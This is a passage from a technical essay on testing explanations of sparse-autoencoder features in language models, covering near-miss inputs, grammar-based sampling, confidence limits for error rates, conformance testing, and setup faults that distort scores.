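max(*F*(*x*₁), *F*(*x*₂), *F*(*x*₃)) − *F*(*y*),

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the three phrases that should activate the feature, *y* is the near-miss, and *F* is again the feature's highest activation. A large positive score means that the expert wrote at least one strongly activating phrase and a near-miss that activated the feature much less.

Experts scored at least as well with the semantic regex on 9 of the 12 features, which is weak evidence for the notation. Each average comes from about six experts. If each format were equally likely to win a comparison, the semantic regex would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and counting ties as wins makes that result even more likely by chance. Boggust and colleagues intended the study to provide qualitative insight, and its individual cases are more informative than the total.

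In one case, the English description of the "expected to" feature added that the phrase is often used to indicate "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". An expert took this as a requirement and wrote the near-miss "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to", which mentions the phrase without anticipating anything. The feature fired strongly on it. Boggust and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding caused by an unnecessary detail. But the input also successfully tested the description as the expert read it, because it showed that the feature doesn't require anticipation. The semantic regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` has no such detail to misread.

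The "p.m." feature caused a similar problem. Its English description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format". One expert took this to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out of the phrases meant to activate the feature. Everyone who received the semantic regex included "p.m."

One weakness of the score is that it doesn't measure how close a near-miss is. A sentence about cheese would probably leave the "p.m." feature inactive and score at least as well as "7 a.m.", although it would show much less understanding of the feature. The instructions asked for a phrase that almost matches, but a better score would also measure how much the expert had changed.

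### Do features respond to reasoning or to its wording?

The explanations so far have been about words and short phrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the much more ambitious explanation that certain features respond to reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. To find features that represent this process, researchers have compared activations on reasoning text and ordinary text. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that responded only to those words would pass the comparison.

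There is a theoretical reason to expect an SAE to favour such words. Ma and colleagues consider an idealised activation with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength *a* along a single direction. The other is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, with total strength *b* spread randomly over *m* directions. If the SAE has exactly one feature for each direction and a penalty λ on total feature activation, the best value for a feature whose true strength is *x* is

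*z* = sign(*x*) · max(|*x*| − λ/2, 0).

The penalty therefore reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If *a* = *b* = 1, *m* = 100 and λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared strength. The reasoning is equally strong overall, but its typical strength in each direction is 1/√100 = 0.1. This is below the cutoff of 0.2, so about 95% of its values become zero and it keeps about 1% of its squared strength. The SAE represents the cue well and loses most of the reasoning. Real SAEs learn their own directions, so this example gives a reason to suspect a problem but doesn't prove that one exists.

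### Finding the candidates

The experiments covered 22 configurations. The 14 main ones paired each of seven model layers with each of two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and the other of general questions. Six more used other models, and two ranked the features by a different measure. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's highest activation on each excerpt. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average activations on reasoning and ordinary text, divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 in each configuration as candidates.

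"Text that involves reasoning" was a poor explanation of most of these candidate features even before the counterexamples, because the features were not very good detectors of reasoning. Their average *d* in the main configurations was between 0.68 and 1.04. In the two extra configurations, which used other rankings, the average AUC was 0.667, so a reasoning excerpt activated the feature more strongly than an ordinary one in only about two thirds of pairs.

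### Adding words to ordinary text

The first test takes text that contains no reasoning and inserts the words that a feature responds to most strongly. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They then inserted three tokens, two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase into ordinary excerpts. They ran eight versions of this procedure, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and took each feature's result from the version with the largest effect.

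They again measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, now between the altered and unaltered excerpts. The last column combines the results for the 14 main configurations, with 1,400 candidates in all. Some features appear more than once because they were candidates for both kinds of reasoning text.

| Class | Threshold | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 44% |
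| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, *p* < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or *p* of at least 0.05 | 26% |

The share in the first three classes ranged from 45% to 90% across the main configurations, and from 43% to 96% across the other eight. The paper's abstract describes the 45% to 90% as features "activating" after the insertion, which overstates the effect in the weakest of the three classes. If activations were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that an altered excerpt activates the feature more than an unaltered one in only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the insertion had no effect and 71% at a *d* of 0.8. The safest conclusion is that inserting a few words had a large effect on 44% of the candidates.

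These altered texts, made by adding something to ordinary text, can reveal the same kind of error as near-misses, which are made by removing something from a text that fits the explanation. For example, the explanation "text that involves reasoning" doesn't cover a web page with "wait" inserted three times, so if the feature fires on that page, the explanation omits something that activates the feature. Adding words also tests the rival explanation that the words alone are enough.

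### Writing counterexamples

The remaining 26% might respond to reasoning, or to a pattern too complex for three inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features per configuration, 248 in the main ones, with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. The procedure went as follows:

1. Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and examples, with the activation at each token, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
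2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the feature's strongest examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.
3. The researchers ran the model under study on all ten and measured the feature's highest activation on each.
4. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once they had at least three successful counterexamples of each kind.
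5. Gemini then used all the results to describe the feature and decide whether it was a genuine reasoning feature.

To count as successful, a text without reasoning had to activate the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning text, and a paraphrase had to stay below 5% of that maximum. Texts in between counted as neither, so small fluctuations are unlikely to have caused the results.

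Ma and colleagues call the first kind false positives and the second kind false negatives, because they are judging the feature as a detector of reasoning. For someone judging the explanation as a prediction of the feature, the errors go the other way:

| Text | What the feature does | In the paper | Error in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no reasoning | Fires | False positive | Omission |
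| Contains reasoning | Stays silent | False negative | Overclaim |

Gemini rejected all 248 features as not genuine, 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 features tested in the other eight configurations.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature of Gemma-3-4B fired in plans for answering questions about AI, but it also fired on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple". Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", whatever comes next. Another feature fired in a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children that begins with the calculation "17 divided by 2 is 8.5". It did not fire on a paraphrase that worded the calculation as "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind". Gemini's explanation was that this feature responds to a first-person style of planning, as in "I need to" and "I should".

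Other counterexamples depend on what counts as reasoning. The candy feature also fired on a text that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The writer then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre looks low. Gemini classified this as text without reasoning, but many people would call it practical reasoning, in which case it isn't an omission.

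Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and may not fit the explanation. One feature's strongest examples are step-by-step plans for an answer, such as what to consider first about the ethics of AI. The corresponding paraphrase states only the conclusion, that the ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. Because it leaves out the steps, the explanation may not cover it, and the feature's failure to activate may not show that the explanation is too broad. The explanation "text that involves reasoning" is so vague that Gemini, which wrote the texts, often had to decide what counts as reasoning. Independent readers who didn't know the activations could have checked those decisions.

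### How much three counterexamples prove

One counterexample refutes the claim that a feature fires on all and only reasoning text. Finding three of each kind makes the refutation more secure, since one or two might be bad examples. The procedure stops once it has three of each, so it shows that errors exist but not how common they are.

A fairly good reasoning feature could easily fail this test. Suppose that only 10% of Gemini's attempts at each kind of counterexample would succeed. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, and if the attempts are independent, the probability of finding at least three successes of both kinds is

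[1 − Σ*ₖ* C(50, *k*) · 0.1*ᵏ* · 0.9⁵⁰⁻*ᵏ*]² ≈ 0.89² ≈ 0.79,

where *k* runs from 0 to 2 and C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 50. So the search would succeed about 79% of the time against a feature that behaved correctly on 90% of texts written specifically to fool it.

The real features probably did much worse than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these needed at most two. If only 10% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 1% of features would have finished within two rounds. Reaching 75% would require about 40% of attempts of each kind to succeed, assuming the same rate for every feature. This rough estimate suggests that these features often fail on texts designed to make them fail. It does not show how often they fail on ordinary text, because Gemini chose its texts to match a suspected weakness.

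To measure an explanation's error rate, a tester should fix the number of texts in advance, run them all and report the share that fail. Searching for counterexamples first is still useful, because if a few texts show that the explanation is badly wrong, there is little point in measuring its error rate.

Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusions to individual features that stood out when they compared reasoning text with ordinary text. A feature might respond to a mixture of wording and reasoning. Reasoning might be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single direction captures. The results are therefore strong evidence against a common way of identifying reasoning features, but they don't show that SAEs contain no information about reasoning.

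### Omissions far from the explanation

Testing with near-misses can reveal only omissions that are close to the explanation. Suppose the feature from an earlier section that fires on clothing and on the name "Ernest" is explained as just `[:field clothing:]`. A tester would replace "shirt" with words from neighbouring fields, such as "necklace", "curtain" or "suitcase". The feature would not fire on any of them, so the explanation would seem to have exactly the right boundary, even though it omits "Ernest".

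No small change to the meaning of "shirt" leads to "Ernest". Random replacements wouldn't help much either, since 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a 0.04% chance of including that name. To find this omission, a tester has to start from the feature, collect texts on which it fires, and check whether the explanation covers them.

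## What does a complete test look like, and what does a pass prove?

A complete test needs three kinds of text: members generated from the grammar, near-misses made from those members, and existing text on which the feature fires. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have published separately, some for software and some for features.

### The procedure

1. Write the explanation as a grammar, with a recogniser for it. Settle the conventions, such as whether "PM" counts as "p.m."
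2. Fix the firing threshold.
3. Give each rule a probability, and decide how many members to generate from each alternative.
4. List the near-miss operators, the changes to apply to members.
5. Collect carrier texts, and confirm that the feature is silent on them without an added phrase.
6. Generate the members, put each one in a randomly chosen carrier, run the model, and record the feature's highest activation on each text.
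7. Apply the operators to members on which the feature fired. Discard any result that the recogniser accepts, and run the model on the rest.
8. Run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, and use the recogniser to pick out excerpts on which the feature fires although the explanation doesn't cover them.
9. Shrink some of the failures to find out which rule causes them.
10. Report the results separately for each rule and each operator, along with the threshold, the probabilities and the number of texts.

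The tester makes the choices in steps 1 to 5 before seeing any results because a tester who has seen the activations could pick a reading or a threshold that makes the explanation look right. The near-misses in step 7 come from members on which the feature fired because its failure to fire on a near-miss means little if it also didn't fire on the original phrase.

### A worked example

Take the feature of GPT-2 Small that Boggust and colleagues describe as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Suppose that a tester limits the field to times in digits on a 12-hour clock:

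1. Phrase → Time *p.m.*
2. Time → Hour
3. Time → Hour*:*Minute
4. Hour → *1*, *2*, … or *12*
5. Minute → *00*, *01*, … or *59*

This grammar covers 12 phrases with a bare hour, such as "7 p.m.", and 12 × 60 = 720 with an hour and minutes, such as "7:30 p.m." The tester gives rules 2 and 3 equal weight and generates 100 texts from each, then makes 50 near-misses with each of three operators. The feature is real, but all the results here are invented:

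| Phrase in the text | Feature fires | Errors in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hour, then "p.m." | 100 of 100 | None |
| Hour and minutes, then "p.m." | 76 of 100 | 24 overclaims |
| Bare hour, then "a.m." | 0 of 50 | None |
| Bare hour, then "pm" | 50 of 50 | 50 omissions |
| Bare hour, then "in the evening" | 0 of 50 | None |

The feature fires on 176 of the 200 members, so the measured precision is 0.88. Another 200 texts would give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured share *p̂* of *n* texts, its limits are

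( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *z* = 1.96, the interval contains the true share in about 95% of repeated tests. Here it runs from 0.83 to 0.92.

The near-misses show that "p.m." is too narrow, since the feature also fires on "pm". They also rule out "any time in the evening", the reading that misled one of the experts, because the feature doesn't fire on "7 in the evening".

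To find the cause of the overclaims, the tester shrinks one of them, "12:38 p.m." The feature fires when the minutes are removed ("12 p.m."), so the failure depends on the minutes. The tester then changes the minutes to 00 and the hour to 10, and the feature still does not fire. It does fire on "9:00 p.m.", so the smallest failing input is "10:00 p.m." This suggests that the feature does not fire when minutes follow a two-digit hour.

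One phrase isn't enough to show this, so the tester sorts the other results by hour. All 24 failures have an hour of 10, 11 or 12, and all 76 successes have an hour from 1 to 9. The fault is in rule 3, which combines minutes with any hour. Rule 4 is fine, because the feature fires on "10 p.m."

Failures can be just as concentrated in real models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The other two models each had a problem in which a single value accounted for over 80% of the mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted a mistake only when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong, which filters out random errors.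 A feature's activation has no random errors, so sorting failures by rule should work at least as well for features.

With only 732 phrases, the tester could also run all of them in a single carrier. If the diagnosis is right, the feature would fire on the 12 bare hours and on 9 × 60 = 540 phrases with minutes, so the exact precision for that carrier would be 552/732, or about 0.75. The tester needs to sample when the grammar is too large to list, or to find out whether the result holds across many carriers.

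### How the sampler changes the score

The example's precision of 0.88 depends on the decision to generate half of the members from each rule. If every phrase were equally likely, only 12 in 732 would have a bare hour, and the same results would give

(12/732) × 1.00 + (720/732) × 0.76 ≈ 0.76.

This is outside the 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.92. There is no contradiction, because the interval accounts only for chance in drawing the texts and not for a different choice of sampler.

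Research on learning grammars from programs builds this dependence into its definitions. Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, describe a tool that infers a grammar for the inputs a program accepts. If *L* is the language of the inferred grammar and *L*\* is the set of inputs that the program really accepts, they define

precision = Pr[*x* ∈ *L*\*], with *x* drawn from *P*(*L*),

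recall = Pr[*x* ∈ *L*], with *x* drawn from *P*(*L*\*),

where *P*(*L*) and *P*(*L*\*) are probability distributions over the two sets. Without those distributions, neither quantity has a value.

For a feature, *L* is the set of texts that the explanation covers and *L*\* is the set on which the feature fires. The grammar's rule probabilities give *P*(*L*). Nobody has a generator for *L*\*, so the tester has to estimate recall from a corpus, and the estimate depends on the corpus. The near-misses can't replace the corpus, because the feature fired on a third of them and that share would change if the tester added a fourth operator.

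Results reported by rule let readers apply their own weights without running the model again. Kim and colleagues use the general method, importance sampling. If the tester draws texts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from a distribution *Q*, the error rate under another distribution *P* is approximately

(1/*n*) · Σ*ᵢ* *f*(*xᵢ*) · *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*),

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. To move from equal weight per rule to equal weight per phrase, each text with minutes counts (720/732)/(1/2) ≈ 1.97 times. The 24 failures then give an error rate of 24 × 1.97/200 ≈ 0.24, which matches the precision of 0.76. The method works only if *Q* gives a positive probability to every text that can fail.

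Kim and colleagues also used it to save computation. They learned which values tended to cause mistakes, sampled those values more often, and then corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to get an equally precise estimate.

The right weights depend on the purpose of the test. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that software testers typically want to cover the possible inputs uniformly, while testers of AI systems want to cover the inputs users will send. Weighting every rule equally is good for finding faults because it tests small branches thoroughly. Someone who will use the explanation to interpret newspaper text should weight the rules by how often newspapers use each form.

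### What zero failures show

The feature fired on all 100 texts with a bare hour, which doesn't prove that it always will. Suppose that each text has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 100 texts produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. In general, the upper limit is about 3/*n* for *n* texts without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for *n* above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications.

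Small error rates take many texts to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are necessary for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₀. It multiplies the odds of *p*₁ against *p*₀ by

((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))*ⁿ*.

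If 100 texts contain no errors, the odds that the error rate is 10% rather than 5% fall by a factor of about 220, but the odds that it is 0.2% rather than 0.1% fall by only a tenth. Passing a test of this size is therefore strong evidence against common errors but almost no evidence about rare ones.

The calculation assumes independent texts, and reusing carriers breaks that assumption. Suppose one carrier in ten prevents the feature from firing. If the tester builds all 100 texts from five carriers, there is a 59% chance that none of the five prevents firing and all 100 texts pass. The tester would then report an error rate below 3% when the true rate is 10%. With a new carrier for every text, the chance of all 100 passing would be about 1 in 38,000.

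The limit also applies only to texts the sampler can produce. The 100 clean texts provide no evidence about "noon" or "half past seven", because this grammar doesn't include them in the field.

### Testing more than once

The 3/*n* rule also assumes a single test of a size fixed in advance. In practice, someone whose explanation fails will probably rewrite it and test again. Suppose that ten successive versions all have an error rate of 3%. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing 100 new texts without a failure, so the chance that at least one version passes is

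1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

Computer scientists solved this problem in the 1980s while studying how a program could learn a set by asking questions about it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the set, and a teacher either confirms that it is exactly right or returns a counterexample. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates this with the pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", the teacher could return a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks (an overclaim) or a winning hand with no equal cards (an omission).

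A real teacher can rarely confirm that a description is exactly right, so Angluin replaces the query with random samples. The learner draws examples from some distribution *D*, checks the description against each, and accepts it if they all agree. For the *i*th description, the number of samples is

*qᵢ* = (1/*ε*) · (ln(1/*δ*) + *i* · ln 2), rounded up.

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error rate and *δ* is the acceptable probability of ever accepting a worse description. If a description's error rate exceeds *ε*, the chance that it passes *qᵢ* samples is at most

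(1 − *ε*)^*qᵢ* ≤ *e*^(−*εqᵢ*) ≤ *δ*/2*ⁱ*.

These probabilities add up to at most *δ*/2 + *δ*/4 + *δ*/8 + … = *δ*, however many descriptions the learner tries. With *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, the learner needs 369 clean samples for the first description and 993 for the tenth, compared with 299 when testing only one description.

The same substitution is still used. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, describe it as the practical option for learning which inputs a program accepts, because answering a true equivalence query is almost always infeasible. Running a model once shows whether a feature fires on a given text, but can't confirm the whole explanation of that feature.

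Li and colleagues' method lets a tester look at the results after every text and stop at any time. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid whenever the tester stops. They designed the method for AI agents and tried it on records of coding agents at work, but it could also be useful for testing a feature. Once the tester has found the fault with two-digit hours, another 20 examples of it add little, and the chance of finding a different fault is more interesting. The limit depends on a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind, which the report by grammar rule could supply.

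### What random samples missed in recurrent networks

Angluin's guarantee limits the error rate only under the distribution *D* that supplies the samples. An experiment on recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, shows how much a poor choice of *D* can hide. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used an algorithm by Angluin to build a finite automaton that accepts the same strings as a trained network. They had to check each proposed automaton against the network.

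They compared two ways of checking. One tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length. The other grouped similar internal states of the network to make a rough second automaton, then looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. Running the network on such a string showed which automaton was wrong, so every counterexample was genuine.

In one experiment, two networks had learned to recognise strings of letters and balanced brackets, and both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. With a limit of 400 seconds, random checking produced automata that were right only for brackets nested two or three deep, because random strings over 26 letters and two brackets hardly ever contain deep nesting. The guided search reached a depth of eight. It also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

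Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The guided search found in 1.6 seconds that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random checking found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from an example address that both methods received at the start.

A near-miss operator would have found this error easily, since deleting the "@" from "2@5.net" gives "25.net". Weiss and colleagues had made negative training examples by altering valid addresses, and the network still got this one wrong, which is a reason to apply each operator to many different members.

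### When a finite test settles the question

For finite automata, a finite set of tests can prove that two systems agree on every string, including infinitely many that nobody has tried. This is conformance testing, in which the tester has a specification and a machine whose inner workings are hidden. The classic technique, the W-method, dates from the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it before extending it to other kinds of automata. It builds each test string from three pieces:

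- a word from the state cover *C*, which contains a word leading to each reachable state of the specification
- any sequence of up to *k* + 1 letters
- a word from the characterisation set *W*, which contains, for any two states that behave differently, a word that one accepts and the other rejects

The words in *C* take the machine to each state it should have, the letters in the middle test each step from there, and the words in *W* check that the step ended in the right state. If the machine has at most *k* more states than the specification and gives the right answer on every test string, it agrees with the specification on all strings.

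Kocsis and colleagues give the example of a four-state automaton that accepts a string of *a*s and *b*s if its second-to-last letter is *a*. The empty word and the words *a*, *aa* and *ab* lead to the four states, so they form *C*. The empty word and *a* are enough for *W*. With *k* = 0, combining the pieces and removing duplicates leaves 14 strings, none longer than four letters. Any automaton with at most four states that classifies these 14 strings correctly will classify every string correctly.

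The grammar for "p.m." is simple enough to convert into a finite automaton, so it could serve as a specification. The difficulty is that we have to assume a limit on the number of states in the machine being tested. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine that follows the specification for the first *N* inputs and deviates afterwards would pass every test.

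They also point out that the number of states in a hidden machine usually can't sensibly be limited to a small number, because each additional yes-or-no variable inside it can double the total. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), a specification with *s* states and *m* possible inputs needs on the order of *s*² · *m*^(*e*+1) tests to allow for *e* extra states, so each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about *m*.

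A language model's inputs are tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Even with a four-state specification and one extra state, the formula gives 4² × 50,000², or 40 billion tests. The number of states a feature needs is limited in principle, because GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens and an automaton with one state for every possible text could reproduce any of its features. But the number of such texts has more than 4,800 digits. A feature may need far fewer states than that, but no known test that uses only inputs and outputs can establish how many.

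Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on states with a weaker assumption, that short sequences of inputs lead from the states the tester already reaches to all the others. They prove that the W-method also works under this assumption, which allows machines with many more states. The assumption still has to be true of the machine, and a tester can't confirm it by running the tests. Some features have conditions that are easy to miss. For example, Friedman and colleagues found a web-address feature that the word "twitter" suppresses. A tester who doesn't think to include that word could try any number of web addresses without discovering the condition.

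A pass on a feature is therefore statistical evidence about a stated set of texts. The same explanation can score well on that measure and poorly on others.

### Three error rates behind one score

In the "p.m." example, the explanation is wrong about 12% of the members under one sampler and 24% under another. Neither figure is its error rate on ordinary text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corpus of 100,000 excerpts contains the following, and that the feature is silent on the rest:

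| Excerpts | Number | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hour, then "p.m." | 60 | Fires |
| One-digit hour and minutes, then "p.m." | 30 | Fires |
| Two-digit hour and minutes, then "p.m." | 10 | Silent |
| Time, then "pm" | 50 | Fires |

The explanation is wrong about 60 excerpts (10 overclaims and 50 omissions), an error rate of 0.06%. A random sample of 1,000 excerpts would contain no errors about 55% of the time. Because the feature is rare, even the useless explanation "this feature never fires" would have an error rate of only 0.14%. Precision on this corpus is 90/100, or 0.90, and recall is 90/140, or 0.64. The low recall comes entirely from "pm".

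The worst case is the text on which the explanation fails by the most, if it fails on any. A single counterexample, such as "10:00 p.m.", proves that the explanation fails somewhere, but no number of passes proves that it never fails. Angluin proves that finding one hidden string among all strings of *n* zeros and ones can take 2*ⁿ* − 1 queries, or just over a million for *n* = 20. If a feature departs from its explanation on one unpredictable text, the tester may have to run nearly every possible text to find it.

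Other methods can estimate failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods on small language models whose inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. A grammar with rule probabilities would also define such a distribution. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's output scores, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

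They care about rare failures because a change in the inputs can make them common. The "p.m." explanation has a precision of 0.90 on the invented corpus, but it would be wrong about almost every line of a late-evening television guide, where nearly every programme starts at a time like "10:00 p.m." or "11:30 p.m."

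## When is a failed test the fault of the test?

A feature might not fire on "10:00 p.m." even if its explanation is correct. The carrier sentence might be suppressing the feature, or the tester might have set the threshold too high or given the model the text in the wrong form. In these cases the tester will normally blame the explanation. A faulty test can also pass a bad explanation if the members and near-misses differ in some way unrelated to what the explanation describes.

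### Texts that don't fit their labels

Suppose the explanation is `[:field month:]` and a program puts "March" into the carrier "They joined the ___ on the capital". The grammar produced the name of a month, but the word doesn't refer to a month in the finished sentence. If the feature doesn't fire, the explanation appears to overclaim. A recogniser that checks only the inserted phrase can't catch this, so someone has to check the finished text, preferably without knowing whether the feature fired on it.

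The opposite mistake affects tests such as clarity, which compare generated texts with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these tests treat every random text as a non-member, although some may fit the explanation. Suppose the explanation is exactly right, but 10% of the random texts are members and activate the feature as strongly as the generated ones do. A generated text then scores higher than the other 90% and, on average, half of the 10%, which gives an AUC of 0.95 and a clarity of 0.90 instead of 1. The effect is negligible for a feature active in 0.1% of text, but it lowers the scores of explanations of common features. The problem can be solved by running the recogniser on the random texts and removing any members.

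Judges can also misread the notation, as Boggust and colleagues observed. A judge that reads `[:symbol color:]` as `[:field color:]` would accept "red", and the feature's failure to fire on "red" would count against the explanation even though the explanation doesn't cover that input.

The tester can measure the judge's errors by giving it strings whose membership a program has already computed. If a share *e* of the texts the judge accepts are not members, and the feature never fires on those, the true precision is the measured precision divided by 1 − *e*. For example, if the measured precision is 0.76 and *e* is 0.05, the true precision is 0.80.

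### Tokens the tester doesn't see

GPT-2 uses one token for "Monday" at the start of a text and a different one for "Monday" after a space. A rarer word may be one token in one position and several in the other. Boggust and colleagues scored their experts' phrases using the strongest of the three activating phrases, partly to allow for such differences. A test with only one phrase for each rule can fail because of how that phrase is tokenized.

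Many models are also meant to receive a special token at the beginning of every text, and leaving it out can ruin a test. Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 features on excerpts that Neuronpedia had stored. The median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it. Without the token, the first real word had an activation vector 29.4 times the typical length, and it received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. A test that takes each text's highest activation would then mostly measure that first word.

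A tester can check for setup errors by recomputing the activations for some of the feature's published examples before testing anything new. If they don't match the published values, the problem is in the setup.

### Carrier text, position and length

In the user study, the single word "Monday" barely activated a feature that responds to weekdays in full sentences. The single word differs from the "Monday" in "The shop is closed on Monday" in its token, its position, and its lack of preceding text. GPT-2 computes the activations at each token only from that token and the ones before it, so a carrier that starts with "Monday is" would not change the feature's activation on "Monday".

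A tester can separate these possibilities by running " Monday" with a space in front, then "Monday" after a few unrelated words, then "Monday" in several kinds of sentence. If the feature fires after almost any preceding text, the single word was a poor test, and every test phrase needs some text before it. If the feature fires only in sentences about scheduled events, the failure was genuine because the explanation "days of the week" is too broad.

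The same reasoning applies to a carrier that suppresses the feature, as "twitter" does for the web-address feature. The suppression may reflect a real condition that the explanation leaves out, so it is better to use many carriers and report any that consistently prevent the feature from firing than to discard them.

A longer text has more tokens that might activate the feature for unrelated reasons. If 0.1% of unrelated tokens do so, a 17-token carrier has a 1.7% chance of containing one and a 64-token carrier has a 6.2% chance. Near-misses in longer carriers would then appear to reveal more omissions. The tester can prevent this by keeping the lengths equal or recording activations only at the inserted phrase and the few tokens after it.

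### One threshold can reverse the result

Suppose the weekday feature's highest recorded activation is 20, sentences with weekdays reach about 12, and weekday names on their own reach about 1. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the user study. With a threshold of 0, "days of the week" has a precision of 1. With a threshold of 5, every weekday name on its own is an overclaim. With a threshold of 15, the sentences fail too, and precision is 0.

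A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues compared scores on units whose correct explanation they knew, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. The correlation between concept labels and activations, which needs no threshold, achieved 0.88 out of 1. The F1 score achieved 0.81, even though they had tuned the threshold it needs on a separate set of units. They suggest that no single threshold works well for every neuron.

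A tester can report the results at several thresholds, or leave a gap between "fires" and "silent", as the study of reasoning features did.

### High scores without the explanation

The faults so far affect individual texts. A test can also have a fault in the way it builds all of its texts, and Chen shows how large the effect can be for the fuzzing score. In each of the stored Neuronpedia runs that Chen examined, a language model had judged whether the marked tokens in 25 or so excerpts fit an explanation. The program that prepared the excerpts worked as follows:

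1. In an excerpt on which the feature fires, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.
2. It counts the active tokens in the firing excerpts, including the weakly active ones, and rounds the average up to get a number *n*.
3. In an excerpt on which the feature is silent, it marks *n* tokens at random.

The silent excerpts usually end up with more marks than the firing excerpts because the first two steps use different thresholds. For GPT-2 features, the averages were 3.6 and 1.9. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores both the text and the explanation, and answers "no" if an excerpt has exactly *n* marks and "yes" otherwise.

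Over 1,001 runs for 500 GPT-2 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it the value of *n*. But a version that uses only the marks in a run, answering "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the largest number in the run, still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma features, the rule that uses *n* clearly did better than the language models (0.981 against 0.794), while the result for the other version was inconclusive.

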